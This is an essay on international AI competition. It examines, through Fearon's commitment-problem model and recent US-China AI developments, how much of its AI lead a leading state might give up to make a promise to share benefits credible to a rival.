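# How Much of an AI Lead a Leading State Should Give Up to Make Its Promise to Share Credible

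## Why a rival doubts a leader's promise to share

A state that leads in artificial intelligence may one day hold far more wealth and military power than any other. Its leaders know that this prospect alarms rivals, and they may promise to share the benefits of AI, and to leave other countries secure, once they are dominant. But a dominant state can break such a promise with little harm to itself. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one of them will later gain the power and the motive to break it. The stronger party can sometimes solve the problem by giving something up beforehand. For a leading AI state, that could include part of its lead over its nearest rival, measured in months, computing power or model capability.

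Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983 to research a shield against nuclear missiles, and he offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union once it worked. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe the offer when Reagan made it at Geneva in 1985. According to the Nuclear Museum, Gorbachev suspected that a working shield would give the United States the advantage in a nuclear first strike.

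The two men met again in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), the declassified American record of the first afternoon, starts with Reagan agreeing that arms reductions came first. The two came remarkably close to agreement on reductions, but not on SDI. Reagan repeated his offer to share SDI and was willing to write it into a treaty. Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously, since the Americans would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. He asked the United States to keep its SDI work inside the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the talks ended without a deal. The U.S. State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986) puts the end at 6:50 p.m. on the second day.

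Gorbachev could doubt Reagan's promise even if he thought Reagan was sincere. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, long before any shield could work, so a later president would have to keep the promise, with a Congress that might not want to. A treaty would not have helped much, because the Soviet Union's main means of punishing a violation was its missile force, which the shield was meant to make useless.

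Gorbachev was in effect asking Reagan to give up part of the American lead. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, later argued that the laboratory limit would have done little harm to a programme at such an early stage. If that is right, Reagan refused a small sacrifice that might have secured a very large arms deal. The case is an imperfect guide to AI, though, because the shield was so far off. The Soviet Union could safely disbelieve Reagan and wait, and in December 1987 the two governments signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles anyway. A rival that expects to fall decisively behind within a year or two has much less time to wait.

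### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and property, so there should be some peaceful division of the stakes that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states fail to reach it. One of his answers was private information, because each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does and has reason to bluff. Rivals in AI have a lot of private information, since satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show which algorithms run inside it. His other main answer, the commitment problem, is more troubling here because it can cause war even between governments that know everything about each other.

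Suppose a leader and a rival have 100 units of value to divide. Either can fight for the whole, but each loses 10 units if they fight. Today they are evenly matched. In a few years the leader's AI will give it a 95% chance of winning.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning a war | 50% | 95% |
| What the leader can expect from fighting | 40 | 85 |
| What the rival can expect from fighting | 40 | −5 |
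| Shares for the rival that neither side would fight to change | 40 to 60 | 0 to 15 |

Today, any split that gives the rival between 40 and 60 is better than war for both sides. Suppose the leader sincerely promises the rival a permanent share of 45. The leader would keep 55, which is better than the 40 it could expect from a war today. But once power shifts in the leader's favor, fighting or threatening to fight is worth 85 to it, compared with 55 from keeping its promise. The leader then reopens the deal, and the rival settles for 15 at most because it would do even worse in a war.

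The rival can work all this out in advance. It expects 40 units from fighting now and 15 or less from waiting, so it fights. The war destroys 20 units that the two could have shared, as both knew it would. Fearon observed that the declining state in such a war fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no later attack.

The general condition is short. Write *p* for the leader's chance of winning today and *q* for its chance after the shift. The rival prefers to fight now if

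100 × (*q* − *p*) > the rival's cost of fighting now + the leader's cost of fighting later.

In the example, the left side is 45 and the right side is 20. If the leader's chance of winning had risen only to 60%, the left side would have been 10. Fighting later would then be worth 50 to the leader, less than the 55 it keeps under the deal, so the same promise of 45 would hold. The leader would be no more honest, but the shift in power would be too small for it to gain by breaking the promise.

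Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this mechanism underlies several causes of war that scholars had treated as separate, including disputes over territory that looks impossible to divide. In each case, power shifts so far and so fast that the side gaining strength cannot offer the other enough compensation. Paying the rival before the shift, when payment needs no trust, sometimes solves the problem, but the leader may not have enough to give. Suppose that the 100 units in the example above arrive every year for ten years, that the shift comes after the first year, and that the winner of a war takes everything still to come. Fighting at the start is worth 490 units to the rival, which is half of 1,000 minus its costs. If it waits, it can collect at most 155, made up of all 100 units from the first year and a total of 55 over the other nine. The leader's present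 wealth is too small to close that gap, but making the shift smaller can close it.

Advanced AI could make the shift in power about as large as possible. A state has a decisive strategic advantage when it is strong enough to impose its will on every rival and to keep doing so. Such a state would be almost certain to win a later fight and would lose almost nothing by fighting, so both sides of the condition change in ways that make its promise less credible. Other countries could punish an ordinary treaty-breaker by cutting trade and ending alliances, but those penalties lose most of their force against a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

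The rival then chooses between preventive attack and acquiescence. Preventive attack is the use of force or sabotage now to stop the leader from becoming much stronger later. Acquiescence here means letting the leader proceed without attacking it, sabotaging it, stealing from it or racing recklessly to catch up. The leader promises to share in order to persuade the rival to acquiesce.

A leader's promise to share will not persuade a rival to stand aside unless it is credible, meaning that the rival believes it because the leader would have reason to keep its word, or be unable to break it, when the time comes. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points out that a promise requires its maker to give something up when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so only when it fails. A promise to share succeeds when the rival has stood aside and the leader has become dominant, so the leader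 has to share after it already has everything it made the promise to get. Slantchev's first remedy is for the party making the commitment to remove its own tempting alternatives, visibly and irreversibly. For a leading AI state, the tempting alternative is domination, and its means of dominating are hard to separate from the lead itself.

How far does the arithmetic carry over to real governments? Three of its assumptions matter a good deal.

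The cost of 10 is far too low for a war between nuclear powers. Raise the cost to 45 for each side and the condition fails by a wide margin, so the rival sits still. This is a serious reason to doubt that a lagging state would start an open war over AI. It is a weaker reason to doubt that it would sabotage a data centre or break into a laboratory's network, because the cost that counts is the cost of the cheapest attack that would work. (How likely such attacks are is a separate matter, and it decides much of what acquiescence is worth.)

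The example also assumes that the prize stays at 100 units, but AI might make it much larger. If the total grew to 1,000 after the shift, a leader that would win 95% of the time could still do better by leaving the rival 60 units than by fighting over them, and 60 is more than the rival could get by fighting now over the original 100. This is the most hopeful argument for waiting, but it holds only if an attack would stop the growth. If the rival could win today and then build the same AI itself, fighting could also win it the larger prize, so growth gives it no reason to wait. Growth is also a weak reason to wait for a government whose main worry is its own survival.

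Finally, the leader in the example takes whatever it can get, but a real leader might be restrained and not use its dominance against the rival. If the rival could be sure that it faced a restrained leader, it could trust the promise of 45 and would have no reason to fight. But it cannot be sure, and an aggressive leader would make the same promise. With the numbers above, and an aggressive leader who would leave it 15, the rival should wait only if it puts the chance of restraint above five in six. Few governments have ever been that confident about an adversary, let alone about whoever will govern it in ten years. Both of Fearon's causes of war are therefore present, because the rival does not know what kind of leader it faces and will have no remedy later if it guesses wrong.

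### Leading first and sharing afterwards

The best-known proposal for sharing the benefits of AI from a position of strength is the "entente strategy", which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, if only a temporary one, before sharing the benefits. It would secure its own supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to build military superiority while offering the benefits of AI to a widening circle of countries in return for their support. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The coalition's worst adversaries would end up isolated, and would eventually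 find it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain as everyone else.

This plan has considerable merit for recruiting countries that were never in the race, since they have little prospect of stopping the leader anyway and some share is better than none. But the adversary receives its offer last, after the shift in power, when it can no longer refuse. The right-hand column of the numbers above shows this case, where any share from 0 to 15 is enough. Amodei hoped that the democracies could turn their superiority into a durable advantage, but the more durable the advantage, the less an adversary can do about a broken promise.

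None of this shows that the coalition would cheat. Amodei plainly meant the offer, as Reagan had meant his. But under the plan, the adversary would have to wait while the coalition cut off the adversary's chip supply and built military superiority, and it would get nothing in that time to help it tell whether the coalition was restrained or aggressive. A government in Beijing that read the essay carefully could reasonably conclude that its best chance to resist was early.

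### The United States and China in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments are now talking about AI, which they were not doing a year earlier. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). China's commerce ministry counts a session at the September trade negotiations as the first dialogue (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next round was scheduled for November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

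*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) American officials have also been quick to set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

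It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks at length but does not mention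 a session of the dialogue. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the round as due that month. Officials may have met quietly, or they may regard the summit itself as the exchange.

The military understanding has a similar gap, since neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It is close to a pure promise, because neither China nor the United States has an evident way to check what happens inside the other's command system.

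Meanwhile, Washington has been protecting its lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne also reports Bessent as saying that American laboratories need to stay ahead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. There may be good reasons for both the restrictions and this position, but a Chinese official judging American intentions has the new restrictions to weigh against a channel with no agreed triggers.

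Nothing in the reported terms of these agreements commits the United States to share models, chips or the income from AI, or to give up any part of its lead. The goodwill also depends largely on the two leaders personally. At Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That assurance covers only their time in office, and the shift in power that worries a rival may come later.

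### The size of the sacrifice

If a promise alone won't convince the rival, the leader has to make a sacrifice, and its size matters. From here on, "sacrifice" means anything the leader gives up or puts at risk to be believed, whether or not it is part of the lead. A sacrifice that is too small convinces nobody, because an aggressive leader would also make it in exchange for an unopposed path to dominance, and because it leaves the coming shift in power as large as before. If the sacrifice is too large, the leader loses more security than it gains from the rival standing aside, and it could even give the advantage to a state that has made no promises.

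There may be a workable range between those two failures. Its lower limit is the smallest believable sacrifice, the least the leader can give up and still make the rival prefer acquiescence to attack. Its upper limit is the largest worthwhile sacrifice, the most the leader can give up before it loses more than it gains from the rival's acquiescence. If the lower limit is below the upper one, a bargain exists and the leader should look for it. If it is above, no concession is worth making, and the leader would do better to keep its lead and prepare for the attack. How much of its lead should a leading state give up, and how would it know that the amount falls within the range?

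## What part of an AI lead is worth, and what it costs to give it up

A leading state needs to know how large its AI lead is before it can decide how much to give up. Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 ranged from a couple of weeks to about eight months, depending on who was measuring and how. The American lead in computing power is much larger, while China is ahead in some uses of AI.

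### Measuring the lead

The most common measure of a lead is time. An evaluator runs a Chinese model through standard tests, or benchmarks, finds the American model that scored about the same, and counts the months between the two releases. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

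In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which trailed only the two newest American models on a ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought the model had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months.

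Tests of hacking ability produced a very different result a week later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 exercises in which a model had to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's engine into a working attack. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the most capable American models did so in 20 of the 41 on average.

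The newest estimate comes from the same British body, the AI Security Institute (AISI). It tracks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the leading ones are Chinese. In July it found them four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, noted that the gap was somewhat longer for extended attacks on whole networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the gap has broadly held, with Moonshot's October model matching an American model from June. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the October model scored 46 or 47 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, 11 or 12 points below the leaders. A lead of four to eight months seems a fair estimate, at least for released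 models.

The lead in computing power is far wider. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites an analysis of chipmakers' plans that projects Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures overstate the gap between the two countries, because Chinese companies also use other domestic chips, smuggled Nvidia chips and rented capacity abroad. Another estimate in the paper is that the United States would have about 11 times China's computing power, but only if Washington tightens its restrictions. The spending gap is similarly large. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years.

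Nobody has directly measured the lead in algorithms. If Chinese laboratories have a small fraction of the computing power and are still only months behind, they must be getting more out of each chip or borrowing from American work, and they probably do both. Chan describes much real invention, such as designs that switch on only part of a model for each word. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. CAISI found V4 cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The American lead in efficiency may therefore be close to zero, although some Chinese progress comes from training on the outputs of American models.

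The evidence on which country leads in the wider economy is mixed. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web (2026). But in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, which matters because companies get most of their AI through the cloud.

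There is no good public estimate, in months, of the lead in military use of AI, so a leading state has to value that lead mostly by guesswork. Anthropic points to Chinese purchases of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Ding thinks the American military is probably the world's best at drawing on private technology firms for cloud computing, and that China lags well behind in sharing technology and staff between its civilian and military industries.

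### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from easy tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a university mathematics contest, so an evaluator who used only that test would find no lead. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. The two models are 460 points apart on CAISI's combined scale. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times DeepSeek V4's.

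Small percentages can mislead in the same way. The Next Web reports a 2.7% gap from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3% for October. Converting either figure into months requires knowing how fast scores on those tests have been rising.

The number of months in a lead also depends on how it is counted, because companies release models in jumps. Suppose a Chinese model comes out in September with a score between those of two American models from January and May. It is eight months behind if the evaluator matches it to the January model and four if the evaluator matches it to the May one. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and compare the lines. The choice of method can change the estimate a lot. Epoch AI finds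 that open-weight models have been four months and eight index points behind since January 2026. But it also finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points is about seven months of progress.

Some of the errors make the leader look further ahead than it is. *How far behind are open models?* points out that researchers often run private tests on Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. Other errors make the rival look closer than it is, because almost every comparison leaves out models that companies have built but not yet released. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, and a rival's planners would surely count it as part of the lead.

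All these figures describe the gap while both sides run at full speed, so they don't show how much lead a state would lose by slowing down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is the gap that would result if the United States slowed down. They separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips and copied model outputs. If a third of China's pace depended on new American models, a six-month American pause would shrink the lead by about four months, because China would slow down too. If China could keep up its pace alone, the same pause would shrink the lead by all six. No published measurement shows which case is closer to the truth.

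### What a month of lead is for

A lead can give a state military security, time to make its own systems safe, and bargaining power. The loss from giving up a month of the lead is different for each.

Among the military uses of an AI lead, hacking has the best evidence. When a new model can find flaws that no earlier model could, the leader's defenders have until the rival catches up to repair them. Anthropic reports that Firefox, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If repairing the most important systems takes five months, a leader with an eight-month lead can give up one month without weakening its defence. Once the lead is down to five months, each further month given up leaves important systems exposed for a month. The leader could use the months above five to attack, but they do little for its defence.

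A leading state can also use part of its lead to make its own AI systems safe. Dario Amodei described this in an interview with ChinaTalk, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months making sure its systems were safe and still be in front. If China were level with the United States, he argued, the United States would have to worry about unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination at once, with no good options. He admitted that the plan might be futile. The two-year lead in his example is also about three times as long as any that CAISI or Epoch AI's average now supports.

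Months that a leader spends on safety and months that it gives up to be believed come out of the same stock. Write *L* for the lead, *d* for the months that defence needs, *s* for the months that the leader wants for safety work, and *c* for the months it can afford to concede. If the tasks have to follow one another, then

*c* = *L* − *d* − *s*.

With a lead of 24 months, five for defence and Amodei's six for safety, the leader could concede 13. With a lead of eight months, it would be three months short of what the two tasks require. The leader needs less time if the tasks can overlap, so that defenders use a new model to repair their systems while its developer is still making it safe for general use. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was roughly this arrangement. With this overlap, the leader needs only the larger of *d* and *s*, so it could concede two months of an eight-month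 lead.

A month of lead spent on safety work can also count, in part, as a concession. Pausing for safety lets the rival narrow the gap, which makes the coming shift in power smaller whatever the leader's motive. But the rival learns little from the pause about which kind of leader it faces, because an aggressive leader also wants AI systems that obey it.

The lead's bargaining value is the hardest part of its worth to estimate. Anthropic argues that safety talks with China go best when the United States has a large advantage, and that a commanding lead would give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. That seems right, but leverage is worth only what the leader can get for it. The leader loses nothing by trading a month of its lead for something it values more, whereas giving that month away for nothing means losing the best deal it could have made. A leader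 that refuses to trade any of its lead gets very little bargaining value from it beyond what others concede out of fear.

The three uses also call for different measures. In July 2026, a leader looking at general rankings would have thought it had almost nothing left to trade, but the browser exercises would have shown a substantial military lead. The browser exercises were the relevant measure for defence against hacking. General rankings may have mattered more to a laboratory deciding whether it could safely delay a commercial release, because customers choose models by overall quality.

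### How the price depends on the path of progress

Giving up a month of lead today may shrink the later lead by more or less than a month. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and gives up two months now, and the contest will matter most in two years. Its lead at that point may be more than two months shorter than it would otherwise have been, or less.

| Path of progress | Lead in two years if it keeps all eight months | Lead in two years if it gives up two now | Eventual cost |
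|---|---|---|---|
| The lead doubles every year | 32 months | 24 months | 8 months |
| The lead stays the same | 8 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| The lead halves every year | 2 months | 1.5 months | Half a month |

The same sacrifice costs 16 times as much in the top row as in the bottom one.

The argument for the top row is that AI is starting to speed up AI research. According to Anthropic, more computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better algorithms, and better models then do more of the work of building their successors. An advantage in chips would become an advantage in algorithms, and then a durable lead in AI. A lead of the same number of months would also represent more progress. If research ran four times as fast, an eight-month lead would equal 32 months of progress at today's pace.

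On this path, the last months of a lead are especially valuable, because a leader that gives up too many falls behind, and the gap then grows in its rival's favor. Measurement errors are therefore dangerous. Suppose a government believed CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead and gave up three months, when the true lead was the two months that DeepSeek's results implied. It would be one month behind. If that deficit doubled every year, it would be four months behind after two years, with no obvious way to catch up.

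The bottom row describes a wasting asset, which loses value whether or not its owner uses it. After Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that even if American companies pulled ahead again, China had shown it could close a gap quickly. Chan's evidence on chips supports a slower decline. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but Chinese companies had nearly 41% by 2025, partly because of American restrictions. If the lead is going to shrink anyway, the leader loses little by trading some of it while it is still worth something to others.

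Amodei accepted part of this in the ChinaTalk interview. He thought China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, so the later catch-up was almost irrelevant. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether AI will transform national power before China has its own supply of advanced chips. If it does, each month of lead is valuable, but if the chips come first, a month is worth little.

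So far the record fits the middle row best. Epoch AI's gap has averaged seven months since 2023, neither closing nor widening rapidly, despite the American advantage in computing power. Its index of the best models has risen in a straight line since September 2024, so it does not yet show AI research speeding itself up. In September, JS Denain of Epoch AI likewise found no very strong evidence in the companies' own figures of imminent self-sustaining acceleration, though OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding tool had been doubling every month (Lambert 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*).

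That record may not be a good guide for much longer. By December, tilmanr and Schaeffer were reading newer assessments as a sign that very powerful AI might arrive sooner than expected. US policy is changing too, and EconoTimes reports that new limits on computing power could stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or longer. A leader should probably assume that giving up a month will set it back somewhat more than a month, and should be wary of giving up so much that an error of a few months would put it behind.

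### The case for the largest possible lead

American officials have for some years treated every month of an AI lead as worth having. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known statement of this view in a speech in September 2022. He said the United States had long used a "sliding scale" for its export controls, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" instead. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

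The sliding scale in effect gave no value to any lead beyond a certain point, so selling older technology to a rival sacrificed nothing. Sullivan's rule gives every extra month of lead some value, which is quite plausible for a technology that helps to improve itself. But an extra month isn't necessarily worth more than anything a rival might offer for it, and "as large as possible" is a workable goal only if a larger lead has no drawbacks of its own.

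In a paper published in May 2026, Anthropic says it thinks Washington may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stops chip smuggling, closes off rented computing power abroad and prevents the copying of American models. In the company's favourable scenario for 2028, China does not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects such a lead to let democracies set the rules for AI, to protect them from hacking, and to relieve the pressure on laboratories to skip safety tests. The company competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants to hold back, which is a reason to check its argument carefully, though not to dismiss it.

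The paper also counts an overwhelming American advantage as a deterrent to aggression. That may be true once the advantage exists, but Fearon's argument suggests that it could encourage aggression while it is still growing, because moving from a lead of eight months to one of 24 is the kind of shift that makes a promise to share hard to believe.

Ding's reply, two weeks later, mostly disputes the urgency. Anthropic claims that a government can field a new military capability within weeks. Ding's research on electricity found that it took decades to transform armed forces, and mattered most in communications, transport and logistics rather than in eye-catching weapons. Even a small team of OpenAI engineers who had AI write all their code spent every Friday for a while cleaning up its code, and Ding asks how long a whole economy or army would take to make the same adjustments. If they take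 ten years, a few extra months of lead have little military value. He also doubts that a large lead makes AI safer, and warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety.

Ding is persuasive about armies but much less so about hacking, because using a stolen or downloaded model to hack requires no new factories and very little reorganisation. Within a week of its release, Kimi K3 got all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, although nobody was defending that network. The sensible course may be to value the two kinds of lead separately, placing a high value on each month of lead in hacking and a fairly low value on each month in most other military uses.

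A leader can't consistently use Ding's view to estimate its own sacrifice and Anthropic's to predict China's fears. If AI changes the balance of power slowly, the leader loses little by giving up months, but China has little reason to attack and a small sacrifice should satisfy it. If AI changes the balance quickly, China may need a large sacrifice just when each month is worth a lot to the leader. The value of a month and the number of months a rival will want are therefore likely to rise together. A bargain is most likely over the months beyond what the leader needs for defence and safety, because a restrained leader has little use for them and a rival has good reason to fear them. If tasks overlap as described earlier, a lead of eight months contains two such months and a lead of 24 contains 18.

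## What a rival's acquiescence is worth

A leader that can spare two months of its lead still has to know what it would get in return. A rival's acquiescence has four parts: no military attack, no sabotage, less theft and less reckless racing. These are worth very different amounts to the leader, and a rival could offer some without the rest.

### Military attack

War with a nuclear-armed rival would cost the leader far more than any other form of resistance, but it is also the least likely form. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied whether the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) could lead to preventive war. By AGI they mean AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. The research organisation RAND published a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive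 Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four variables:

- what kind of shift in power a state expects;
- how well the available kinds of attack would work;
- what those attacks would cost;
- how sure the state is that conflict is coming anyway, either as a war or as excessive demands once its rival is stronger.

Leaders are most likely to attack when they believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. The risk falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, because a state that is behind can expect to catch up.

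Giving up part of the lead reduces the expected shift in power, while a credible promise to share makes the rival less sure that it will face demands later. Neither makes it harder for the rival to attack or increases the losses it would suffer if it did, so the leader has to do that by other means.

After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Before attacking, a government would have to believe that the shift will be decisive and irreversible, that it will leave the country at the mercy of enemies set on destroying it, that force can prevent this, and that the fighting will not grow into a general war with the same result. If a government had an even chance of holding each of these beliefs, independently of the others, it would hold all four about 6% of the time. The beliefs are probably not independent, since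 a frightened government may well adopt several together.

James Fearon doubts that the shift could be so decisive. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will not make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and cut its systems off from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a rival with a secure nuclear force could fall far behind in AI and still survive as an independent state. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, correctly or not.

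This makes careless talk dangerous for the leader. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), cite Dario Amodei's argument for using superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to achieve "robust military superiority". They argue that an adversary that saw such a project as a threat to its existence might risk a limited attack on American data centres and chip factories if it thought it could contain the war. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that preventive war is particularly plausible when a state cannot or will not credibly commit not to dominate others.

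The leader's gain from the rival not attacking is a small reduction in an already small risk of an enormous loss. If a concession cut the chance of nuclear war from 2% to 1%, it could easily be worth several months of lead. But nobody can measure a change that small, so a government could claim one to justify almost any concession it liked.

### Sabotage and theft

The value of avoiding sabotage is easier to estimate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI. They argue that a rival has reason to do this because its survival is in danger whether the leader controls superintelligence or loses control of it. The rival could start by hacking a training run and, if necessary, go on to physical attacks on data centres. Since each side can do this to the other, neither dares to try for dominance. They call this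 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the AI powers.

On this view, a leader cannot count on acquiescence while it is visibly trying to dominate. Hendrycks and his co-authors object to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence partly because its supporters assume that rivals would put up with a lasting imbalance. The historical precedents in their paper are less convincing. One is Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the other is American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. In both cases the stronger side would have been the attacker, and it held back.

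Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the theory into three claims and gives a probability for each, with the United States as leader and China as rival:

| Claim | Probability, if the claims above it hold |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
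| China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying all three gives a chance of about 25% that the theory describes what will happen. For a leader deciding what acquiescence is worth, the more useful figure is the 42% chance that China fears disempowerment and then carries out damaging attacks. If those attacks cause a delay of six months or more, the expected loss is at least two and a half months, all of which comes off the lead if China's own work continues in the meantime. These are one analyst's judgements about unprecedented events, so the figure is very rough, but it suggests that freedom from sabotage is worth months of lead rather than days.

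Delaney's 42% is compatible with a low probability of war. It covers cyberattacks and deniable acts such as paying criminals to cut a data centre's cables, which Delaney considers much more likely than missile strikes. There are also good reasons why China might do less than the theory predicts. Attacks on American soil could bring fierce retaliation. No clear line separates an acceptable AI project from an intolerable one, so the United States could expand its projects in steps that are each too small to provoke a response.

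A leader can also protect itself instead of giving up some of its lead for a rival's acquiescence. The RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attacker cannot stop AGI development by destroying a few sites. A later RAND strategy, called AGI Rideout, also relies on resilience and would not slow American progress. If hardening reduced the expected loss from two and a half months to one, the rival's promise not to sabotage would be worth only one month, and the leader should not give up more than a month of its lead for it.

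However, if sabotage is the rival's last means of stopping a leader it distrusts, hardening gives the rival a reason to attack before the protection is complete. Supporters of MAIM want data centres to stay visible and far from cities so that sabotage remains possible and kills fewer people. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. That seems better, because protection makes an attack less likely to succeed and assurance gives the rival less reason to attempt one.

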